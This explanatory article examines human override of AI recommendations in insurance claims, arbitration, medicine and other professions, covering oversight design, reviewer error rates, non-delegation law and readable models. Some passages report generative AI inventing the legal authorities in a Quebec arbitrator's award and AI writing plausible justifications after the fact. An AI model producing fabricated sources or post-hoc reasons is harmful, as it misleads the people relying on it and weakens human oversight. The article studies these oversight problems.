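# Human Override of AI Recommendations in Legally Consequential Professional Decisions

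## What it means to override an AI recommendation

Human override is the power of an authorised person or body to reject, change or reverse an artificial intelligence (AI) system's recommendation. It matters most where a decision alters someone's legal position, such as when an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, a bank turns down a loan, an arbitrator dismisses a claim or an official stops a benefit. Professionals used to make such decisions alone, but many now start from an AI recommendation. In 2024, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of American state insurance regulators, surveyed large health insurers. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of them said they used AI for prior authorization (deciding before a treatment whether to pay for it) and 44% for deciding claims.

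The professional usually has formal authority to make the final decision. People disagree about how much that authority matters in practice, who should have it, and what information that person needs to see.

### One claim, from the file to the refusal letter

A hypothetical patient has a slipped disc, and her surgeon wants to operate. Her insurer counts the operation as medically necessary only after six weeks of physiotherapy. She has done the six weeks, but with a physiotherapist she paid for herself, and the only record is a scanned letter deep in her hospital file. The insurer uses an AI agent that checks whether a patient meets the criteria, then generates a recommendation and the correspondence. Mello and colleagues found agents of this kind on the market.

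1. Before any claim arrives, managers at the insurer decide which treatments the agent may assess, which coverage rules it applies and which letters it may send unaided. They could keep spinal surgery off the list.
2. The hospital submits its request with sixty pages of records. The agent extracts the diagnosis and treatment history and compares them with the coverage rule. If the records conflict, it can refer the file to a member of staff.
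3. The extracted history contains no physiotherapy. The agent produces a recommendation to refuse, a half-page summary of the file and a draft letter. Nothing has happened to the patient yet.
4. A doctor whom the insurer employs opens the case. She can confirm the refusal, approve the operation instead, or ask the hospital for more records.
5. She confirms. The letter joins a queue that the agent empties at six in the evening, and until then a supervisor can pull it out.
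6. The agent sends the letter and closes the request. The hospital gives the operating slot to someone else.
7. The patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then to a reviewer outside it. A regulator may later examine the insurer's refusals, and the patient may sue.

People can step in at points 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Points 4 and 5 are the only ones where someone who knows what the agent recommended can stop the refusal before it reaches the patient.

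Several American states legally require the doctor at point 4. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse a claim as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a bill in 2025 requiring a health care provider to review a claim before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The National Law Review describes a similar rule in Washington State, in force since June 2026.

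### The basic terms

A recommendation is an output that proposes a particular decision in a particular case, before anyone has acted on it. "Refuse this claim" is a recommendation. A 70% probability that the patient will recover without surgery is only a prediction, although a busy office may treat it as a recommendation. Execution is the moment a decision takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because each raises its own question of responsibility. The question for a prediction is whether it is accurate and fair, and for a recommendation whether its grounds hold up. For a decision, it is whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex", and for an execution, whether the actor had authority to do it and can undo it. In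 the invented case, the recommendation's grounds were incomplete because the agent's summary left out a letter that was in the file. The recommendation became a decision when the doctor confirmed it, and the decision took effect at six in the evening.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a model's control over its own processes and tools. Here an AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal and can act on its own recommendation unless something stops it. How readily it can act depends on its autonomy. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a high-autonomy agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a low-autonomy agent as one that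 pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capability. The insurer could use the same software to draft letters or to send them. If a person must approve every refusal before it is sent, the arrangement is review before execution.

A system is a black box to a person who relies on it but cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The same system may therefore be a black box to the doctor, who sees only a summary and a verdict, but not to an engineer who can use the agent's logs to trace the missing letter to a failed scan. An explanation is information offered to show why a system gave a particular output, whether or not it matches what produced that output. The explanation "No evidence of physiotherapy" might describe the step that led to the refusal, or the software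 might have generated it afterwards as a plausible reason. The doctor cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine misses. Psychologists have measured it in many professions. Mello and colleagues worry that it can arise when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, because a medical reviewer may then come to the file with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They would have insurers attest that, in complex cases, a medical professional assesses the request without an AI tool first curating the summary and recommending a denial.

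### Escalation, appeal and the stop button

Three other remedies look like override, and a firm may offer one of them while claiming to offer another.

In escalation, the system refers a case to a person because its output is uncertain or the case lies outside its limits. This would have happened at point 2 if the agent had flagged conflicting records. An override depends on a person noticing a fault that the system did not flag. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between handover, where people take over because the AI has failed or reached the limits of its competence, and error detection, where people must identify the bad output themselves. Escalation does not help the patient with the slipped disc, because the physiotherapy letter was missing from the extracted history and the agent therefore had no conflict to report.

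An appeal comes after the decision has been executed. The outside reviewer at point 7 may reverse the refusal, which is also an override in the broad sense, but by then the patient has lost her operating slot and has had to make the effort to complain. Much of the argument about review before execution concerns decisions like this one, where a later correction repairs only part of the damage.

Switching a system off stops every case, including those it was handling well, and leaves earlier decisions in place. The EU's AI Act treats this as a separate power from overriding an output. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and another clause covers interrupting the system through a "stop" button or something similar. According to the Commission, these duties begin on 2 December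 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer can override an AI recommendation only with both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to act on it. A doctor who spots the missing physiotherapy cannot override the recommendation if the screen offers only a "confirm" button, and a doctor with full authority can hardly do so with forty seconds per file. Mello and colleagues also report a concern that insurers press their reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs.

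### Deciding and supervising

Writers on AI oversight often use the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them causally rather than spatially. A person is in the loop, or constitutive, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or corrective, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

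An older scale of automation levels puts the two designs at adjacent levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind, and the invented case supports them. If the doctor is called away and does nothing all afternoon, the file waits when her sign-off is required, but the refusal goes out at six when she has only a veto window. An insurer could still describe both designs as "physician review".

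A firm can give its doctors different powers over approvals and denials. Mello and colleagues favour automating the approval of requests that clearly deserve it, as most do, and requiring thorough human review before a denial. Under this scheme, a denial takes effect only if a doctor agrees to it, whereas the most a doctor can do about an automatic approval is intervene to stop it.

A person whose approval is required is not necessarily an effective check. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is still in the loop on Baum and Laux's definition, since the output would not take effect without the click. But they do not count that person as an overseer, who must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a well-prepared monitor who can intervene may protect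 people better than someone who approves every case perfunctorily. This conceptual argument does not show how often approval becomes perfunctory, but it explains why a signature alone does not satisfy legal tests of meaningful human involvement. Under those tests, a person counts as part of a decision only if he or she can and does influence its outcome. Darapaneni and colleagues list different failures for the two roles, with rubber-stamping under pressure of volume for people who approve each decision, and fading vigilance and alert fatigue for people who monitor.

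Timing also matters, though the order of events matters more than how much time has passed. The supervisor who pulls the letter from the queue at half past five acts hours after the doctor confirmed, but Baum and Laux would class this as synchronous intervention because the output has not yet taken effect. A weekly audit of refusals is asynchronous. It may change how the agent handles next month's claims, but it cannot stop this letter. The managers who set the agent's limits at point 1 and revise them from experience exercise what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

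One person often has to fill both roles. The insurer may expect the doctor to sign each refusal and also to watch for recurring faults in the agent. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, since someone who keeps a process running is badly placed to view it with detachment. They suggest adding a structurally independent overseer at a higher level and designing the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from outside benchmarks.

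They also ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. The insurer's doctor could in principle, because she can read the scanned letter, but in practice it depends on whether she opens the file or reads only the summary.

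### Who can review the refusal

A reviewer is a person who examines a recommendation in an individual case and can override it. An oversight body is an institution that supervises reviewers or systems. Reviewers and oversight bodies form several levels, and those at higher levels generally see more cases but less of each one.

The professional spends a few minutes on one file, and she is the only person in the chain whose routine job is to look at the individual patient before the decision takes effect.

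The next level is an internal supervisor or committee. A supervisor can withdraw a single letter, but the main advantage at this level is that a supervisor or committee can see patterns across cases. Forty refusals in a month for missing physiotherapy would look odd to anyone who counted them, even if each one looked ordinary to the doctor who signed it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. In their radiology example, the radiologist overrides one reading, while a governance committee restricts the AI tool to certain groups of patients.

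Licensing boards and regulators are independent of the firm. A medical board has power over the doctor's licence, and an insurance regulator has power over the company. KFF reports that Texas allows its insurance commissioner to inspect an automated system for reviewing claims at any time. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model bulletin under which regulators may ask how an insurer developed and uses its AI. These powers mostly concern how the insurer treats everyone it covers. For her own claim, a patient with private insurance can use the external review that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 made available. The reviewer is independent of the plan and can reach a different decision.

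Going to court is the last and slowest way to challenge a denial. Patients have brought class actions over the use of algorithms in denials, arguing that nobody assessed them individually, and KFF reported in May 2026 that these cases were still in court. The US Department of Labor settled a related case against a large claims administrator, which it accused of denying claims in bulk without individual medical evaluations, though the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The settlement set up a fund for the people affected.

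All the levels outside the firm share a weakness in that they act only when somebody brings the matter to them. Patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, according to Mello and colleagues, partly because they struggle to understand the letters. In one study of Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the federal programme for older people), nearly 82% of appeals against refused authorizations succeeded at least in part. This doesn't mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the hospital sends in a missing document. But it does suggest that many refusals would be overturned on review, and most are never reviewed.

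### Four outcomes and a formula

Human review of an AI recommendation doesn't always improve the decision. A reviewer may rely on the system too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and override accurate outputs (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*). If a doctor reviews only recommendations to refuse a claim, and can either keep the refusal or pay the claim, there are four possible outcomes: the doctor keeps a correct refusal, keeps a wrong one, overrides a correct one, or overrides a wrong one.

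| | Doctor keeps the refusal | Doctor overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was right | A correct refusal stands | The insurer pays a claim it does not owe (new error) |
| Recommendation was wrong | The patient loses cover she is due (missed error) | The patient gets her operation (caught error) |

Three numbers determine how often each occurs. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors that survive review are e(1 − c). The errors that review adds are (1 − e)f. So

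error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

and review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the doctor reviewing them catches 40% of the errors. She corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 28.5 errors on average, for a total of about 58, which is more than the 50 the AI would have made alone. If she overturns only 1% of them, she adds 9.5, for a total of about 40. She breaks even when she overturns about 2.1% of the correct recommendations.

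Review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. On average, the doctor makes 20 correct overrides in both versions, out of 48.5 in the harmful version and 29.5 in the helpful one. An insurer that counted only overrides would find more of them in the harmful version and might take this as evidence of vigilance.

As the AI improves, a doctor reviewing its recommendations must be more discerning to overturn more wrong ones than correct ones. At a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, the figure is 99. A doctor who still caught 40% of the errors would then have to overturn fewer than about 0.4% of the correct recommendations.

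Researchers have a standard way of separating a reviewer's skill from a reviewer's suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of faulty outputs as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people tell a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models act as the overseers, defines the hit rate as errors correctly rejected and the false-alarm rate as correct recommendations wrongly rejected. These are c and f. From them one can compute sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones:

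d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The harmful doctor, with c at 40% and f at 3%, has a d′ of about 1.63. Suppose that she keeps this skill but overrides only when she is surer of her ground, so that f falls to 1%. On the standard model c then drops to about 24%. She now catches 12 errors instead of 20, yet the total after review is about 47, slightly better than no review. She has improved the outcome without getting any better at spotting mistakes.

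Making reviewers more suspicious of the AI is easy, but it does harm. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Applied to the 1,000 claims, those rates would leave less than one of the agent's errors but add about 551 new ones, because reviewers would reject that many correct claims. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, concludes that a test scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and scoring false alarms too.

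The formula depends on assumptions that often fail in real decisions. It assumes there are only two options, so rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. But a doctor choosing a drug dose can reject a bad recommendation and choose another bad dose. The formula also treats c and f as fixed, though both may change with workload and with how rarely the AI errs. Finally, it assumes that someone can later determine which decisions were right.

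The assumption that matters most in insurance is that all errors are equally harmful. Wrongly refusing a patient an operation may harm her far more than one wrongful payment harms the insurer. If a wrongful refusal counts k times as heavily as a wrongful payment, the condition becomes kec > (1 − e)f, and even the doctor who overturns 3% of correct refusals does more good than harm once k exceeds about 1.4.

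## The view that a qualified person must make the decision

Many lawyers, clinicians and regulators think the law or an agreement has given some decisions to a particular person, who must make them even if a machine would get more of them right. Error rates can show whether human review makes a set of decisions more accurate, but on this view accuracy doesn't determine who may make them.

### The argument

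1. The law, or a contract, entrusts certain decisions to a named or licensed person.
2. It does so because that person has the judgement to make them and will answer for the result.
3. Someone who holds a power on trust may not pass it to anyone else without permission.
4. Software has no licence to lose and cannot answer for what it does, so it cannot take the person's place.

Therefore the person must actually judge the case, however accurate the software is.

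California entrusts the practice of medicine only to licensed natural persons, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A doctor may use AI as a tool, but the AI may not itself diagnose or treat anyone. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) quotes a state senator who argues that AI should not act as a therapist because it does not carry a licensed professional's legal or ethical responsibilities. The rule that someone who holds a delegated power cannot delegate it again is much older than computers, and lawyers know it by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*.

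Suppose a patient agrees to an operation by a particular surgeon. Once she is under anaesthetic, the surgeon lets a gifted but unlicensed friend operate instead, and the friend does a better job than the surgeon would have. Most people would say that the surgeon wronged her, even though she is healthier as a result. She had agreed to be operated on by one specific person, whom a licensing board could hold to account.

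Some people who hold this view argue that personal judgement produces better decisions because a professional who must answer for the outcome takes more care, a claim that evidence could refute. Others argue that people are owed a decision by someone answerable, whatever the results. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute this second argument, but its defenders have to say how many extra errors a patient or litigant should accept in order to have an answerable person decide.

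The rule against delegation also lets a power-holder delegate with permission, so a legislature or the parties to a contract could allow a machine to do more. For example, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to approve, can be used only if both sides agree. The argument that a machine should never decide, even with consent, therefore has to rest on answerability. Critics reply that a hospital or a developer can pay damages for faulty software. Damages would compensate the patient, but they would not give her a person who weighed her case and can explain the outcome.

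### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court applied the argument to an arbitrator. Centre de Santé Osman, which provided residential care for adults under contract to the province's health service, wanted about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available and received no payment. The local health authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that autumn. Under the governing agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

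The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The one they chose held a half-day hearing in July 2025 on whether the notice had come too late. A month later he ruled that it had and dismissed the claim. Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul his award.

They argued first that the 90-day limit broke a rule of public policy against shortening limitation periods by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this in April 2026. A court hearing such a challenge may not re-examine the merits of an award, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar notice clause against a building contractor. So the law may well support the arbitrator's result.

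Their second argument was that the arbitrator had given part of his job to generative AI. Quebec's procedural code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, but it allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator significantly breached the agreed procedure. The judge therefore had to decide whether that procedure required the arbitrator to do the work himself.

The judge held that it did. Parties to an arbitration give up the ordinary courts in return for choosing who decides, and they are entitled to expect a decision from that person. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only the arbitrators' opinion. Public confidence in arbitration depends on both requirements. The judge added that Canadian courts have long held that a decision-maker often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it in writing. If so,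 an arbitrator who delegates the writing of reasons loses one of the main tests of his own decision.

The judge accepted that arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and notes from the lawyers, and may consult colleagues, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. He also saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, and noted that lawyers already use language models to summarise documents, transcribe recordings, polish text and search for precedents. The health authority had pointed to cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan observed that federal judges had upheld the decisions in those cases only because the evidence showed that an officer had made them.

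The evidence about the arbitrator came from the text of his award, which cited five authorities for its own reasoning: a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, the reference numbers of the judgments led to unrelated cases, and the earlier award did not exist. A real tribunal decision with a similar number concerns a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, but the arbitrator had cited his source to show that tribunals accept such limits in contracts. The health authority objected that the claimants had brought no expert to prove the use of AI. The judge replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Since every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He annulled the award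 and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

Invented citations do not establish that the arbitrator delegated his judgement. He could have made up his own mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases, and the award would look the same. But this possibility matters less on the court's account, in which writing reasons tests a first impression. An arbitrator who never read the cases never found out whether they supported him, so he skipped that test even if the first impression was his own.

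The judgment is less persuasive on AI in general than on arbitration. The judge describes computer programs as following a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, and so as too rigid for decisions that call for discretion. This description fits older rule-based software much better than the language models that lawyers now use, which adapt readily to the details of a case. He makes a better point when he quotes the legal scholar Richard Re, who argues that a court must justify its decision itself, even if somebody else has a sound justification for it.

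### Would an accurate draft have survived?

The court did not decide this. Sheehan said that not every award that contains a wrong reference, or that was drafted with some use of AI, should have the same outcome. A court must weigh how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award. In this case the false authorities were central, so a party could reasonably think that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had checked them. The judge could imagine a different result where the AI's part was minimal or concerned a lesser issue. He also noted that in an ordinary appeal, where the higher court may look at the merits, a decision free of error might stand despite a procedural breach.

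Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, argues that if the arbitrator had verified his authorities, using AI to draft the award would not in itself have justified annulling it. It describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award, and says the ruling may guide courts elsewhere because Quebec's code closely follows the international texts on which many countries base their arbitration law.

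The commentary is probably right about the outcome, but the court's judgment gives some support to the opposing view. Suppose an arbitrator asks a model for a complete award, has an assistant confirm that every case exists, and signs it after a glance. The parties chose him but received a machine's reasoning under his name. That is a full breach of what the court says parties are entitled to, though they would struggle to show that it changed the result. A strict believer in non-delegation would say they shouldn't have to, since they bargained for the arbitrator's judgement and did not get it.

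They would also struggle to find out. The claimants in ARIHQ discovered the problem because the citations could not be traced. An accurate draft would contain no such errors, and the secrecy of deliberations, which the court treated as a reason against delegation, also stops the parties from asking how the arbitrator wrote the award.

### California's two bills

California legislators spent much of 2026 trying to turn the same principle into rules for clinics. Their first bill, AB 1979, was initially close to a ban. The March version barred health facilities from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Nurses Association, wanted care decisions to "remain in the hands of licensed health care professionals" (*A.B. 1979*, 2026). The California Hospital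 Association opposed the bill as far too broad, but in its letter to the committee it also insisted that licensed professionals keep full authority over decisions. The two sides disagreed about how much AI may do before a professional decides.

Each round of amendments then weakened the duty. An earlier *Legislative Analysis* by the Medical Board of California (2026) records that in April the bill forbade any clinical decision based "solely" on AI output, a word that also limits when Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation applies. The bill also required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on such output. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 30 September 2026, and as an ordinary statute it takes effect in January 2027. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the final version drops the clause about decisions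 based solely on AI and requires facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgement. A separate clause bars AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person.

Exercising judgement is very different from retaining the ability to exercise it. A doctor who accepts every AI recommendation for a year still has that ability. Her employer would have breached the April text, which required her to exercise judgement. Under the final text, the test is whether the employer left her free to disagree, which a regulator can at least check by looking at software settings, staffing and internal rules.

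The second bill, SB 903, concerned psychotherapy and required more. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, its author meant it to make clear that AI could be a licensed professional's tool but could not take the professional's place. In the July version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences analysed, AI could not make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions or screen patients unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did. Therapists would have been responsible for using the tools appropriately, and employers for any tool they required. The bill required a professional to review AI analysis of a client's progress but not AI-written therapy notes, although a therapist may well work out what she thinks of a session by writing it up.

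The bill passed the Assembly by a final vote of 74 to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the need for direct approval of routine screening results, and invited further work on protecting professional judgement. He also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override AI. Bihorac concludes that California has left judgement with clinicians but has not settled what happens when using it means resisting a system that the hospital has bought and told everyone to use. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reports a similar worry from the president of the California Labor Federation, who welcomed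 the new laws but said that unions still had work to do to "demand human oversight" in health care.

### Who may refuse care

Rules about insurance refusals are clearer about what the professional must do, because they apply to a particular act. California, like Illinois and other states, has such a rule. Its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to determine medical necessity. Insurers may use AI, but the software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, and it must take account of the patient's own history instead of relying only on group data. For the patient with the slipped disc, the refusal must come from the insurer's doctor, though the law does not say how long the doctor must spend on the file.

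The federal Medicare programme has a similar rule in its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model, a trial that began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. This is in tension with the idea of entrustment, because the clinician works for a firm that gains when she recommends against payment, and an arbitrator with a comparable stake in the result would have to stand down.

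### Lawyers, engineers and auditors

Other professions allow far more delegation, and they differ over what the responsible person must do before signing.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI as a starting point, but not to rely on it alone for work that calls for professional judgement, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion treats AI somewhat as the profession treats a junior colleague, whose work a lawyer may adopt after suitable supervision. It is advisory, and each state sets and enforces its own rules of conduct.

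Engineers have a stricter tradition. American states generally let a licensed engineer put her seal only on work that she did herself or that others did under her "responsible charge", meaning her direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers does not accept that reviewing finished drawings gives responsible charge to an engineer who had no part in developing the design. Taken literally, this position is a serious obstacle to AI-generated plans. An engineer who sets the loads, chooses between options and directs each revision could still claim control of the work, but one who only checks a complete bridge design, however carefully, may not be able to. Among these professions, engineering comes closest to the Quebec court's view that judgement happens during the work and that a final inspection cannot replace it.

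Auditing shows how much work can be delegated while one person stays responsible. In Britain, the senior auditor signs the report on a company's accounts in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs and names the partner in a public filing. In both countries the partner answers for the work of dozens or hundreds of people, most of which the partner has never seen in detail. Auditors accept this because the partner plans and supervises the work and forms the final opinion on the evidence. If that is enough when junior staff do the work, using software for the same tasks does not obviously breach the partner's duty. The non-delegation argument then applies only to the final opinion, and its strength depends on how much judgement the partner still exercises in forming it.

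### Judges

The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which the Quebec court quoted, forbid judges from delegating their decision-making authority to anyone, including a computer program. India may soon have more detailed rules. The Supreme Court of India (2026) published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* on 3 June 2026, and SCC Online's *Courts May Use AI, Judges Retain Control* (2026) gives 20 June as the deadline for comments. The regulations would bind the Supreme Court only from a date the Chief Justice sets by official notice.

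Choudhury, who reported on the draft for the legal news site Bar and Bench, says it permits AI for research, drafting, translation, transcription and case management. The draft bars AI from deciding cases or predicting the outcome of bail applications, and leaves questions of law, fact and justice to judges alone. Lawyers who use AI for pleadings or evidence must tell the court. There were practical reasons for both the permissions and the limits. Chambers mentions more than 93,000 pending matters in March 2026 and a case in which an Indian trial court relied on precedents that AI had made up.

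The Indian draft separates deciding from drafting, but the Quebec judgment treats the two as hard to separate. If the permission to draft extends to judgments, a judge could decide on a result, have software write the reasons and still comply with the rule. Sheehan would object that the judge has skipped the stage at which she might have changed her mind.

### When the signature is empty

The most damaging objection to this view is that a professional can sign off on a recommendation without exercising judgement, as in the perfunctory approvals that Baum and Laux describe. Requiring a licensed person's approval may then make matters worse, because the patient believes that a doctor considered her case and the insurer can say that one did. AB 1979's author conceded in her case for the bill, as the Medical Board of California quotes it, that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She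 cited a 2023 study in which qualified clinicians were free to disagree with a systematically biased model, but their diagnostic accuracy still fell from 73% to 62% when they had its help.

Defenders reply that signing without exercising judgement breaks the rule, and that violations are a reason to enforce it. The arbitrator in Quebec signed his award, but the court found that he had not exercised his own judgement and annulled the award. Engineers treat sealing unsupervised work as misconduct for the same reason. Defenders add that even a signature given without judgement identifies a person whom a board can question and, if necessary, strike off. If the software decides alone, a patient with a complaint may find that the hospital, the developer and the insurer all blame each other.

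They can also ask for rules about the work a professional does before signing. A law could require her to write the reasons for a refusal herself, or to read the file before she sees what the AI recommends. Mello and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which insurers would attest to an uncurated review in complex cases. Employers resist such rules because they take time, and Newsom's objection to approving every routine screening result shows that some politicians who support professional judgement will not require it everywhere.

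The reply is strong in principle, but enforcement depends on being able to tell whether the person who signed actually reviewed the case. In Quebec this was easy because the AI had invented its sources. Better systems will do so less often, and their documents will look increasingly like the work of a careful professional. An insurer's refusal letter that cites the correct coverage rule and the patient's real diagnosis doesn't show whether the doctor read anything. A regulator would need a record of whether she opened the hospital file, how long she spent on it, and whether she looked at the scanned letter from the physiotherapist.

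## The view that reviewers need to see the reasons

A doctor who opens every file and is free to disagree with the AI's recommendation may still lack the reasons she needs to assess it. Suppose the insurer's agent shows her only the word "refuse". She can read all sixty pages and reach her own answer, but if that answer is "approve", she can't tell whether she overlooked something on page 41 or the agent missed the physiotherapist's letter. If the screen also shows "no record of six weeks' physiotherapy", she knows what to look for and can settle the matter by finding the letter.

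People who hold this view conclude that the power to override a recommendation is useless to a reviewer who can't see the reasons for it. Without those reasons, she can't reject the recommendation on its merits. She can only trust or distrust the system in general, and general distrust leads her to overturn correct recommendations along with wrong ones.

The patient needs reasons too. If the letter mentions the missing physiotherapy, rather than just saying "not medically necessary", she knows which document to send. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them, and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress.

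"Reasons" can mean a justification (grounds that would support the result if true) or a causal account of what in the input produced the output. A justification may be enough for the doctor. If the patient really had no physiotherapy, the coverage rule supports a refusal, however the agent arrived at it. But someone who suspects discrimination needs more than that. A lender's model might mark down applicants from certain postcodes, and the lender might truthfully tell one of them that her credit history is short, even though the short history didn't affect the result.

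Software can now produce justifications in bulk. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes how predictive AI can propose the result that similar past cases received, and generative AI can then write reasons for it. An overworked official would have a complete decision to rubber-stamp. Defenders of the view that reviewers need to see the reasons therefore have to ask for reasons that someone can check. Experiments on whether reviewers do check them have had mixed results.

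### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes the most radical remedy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that developers should build models that are understandable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and attach an explanation, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If the simple model always matched the complex one, nobody would need the complex one. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a reviewer cannot tell whether her case is one of them. Even when the two models give the same answer, they may base it on different facts.

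Rudin disputes the objection most developers would raise, that readable models are less accurate. She considers it largely a myth where the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of convictions. Such a dataset usually allows many models that predict about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but Rudin and her colleagues found a set of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on explaining black boxes.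 Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, whose accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of the best black boxes.

A readable model also helps people contest errors. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a very good record and a high COMPAS score. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, he found a wrong answer on his assessment form, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the developer of COMPAS kept the weights secret. With a points table, he could have calculated the effect himself.

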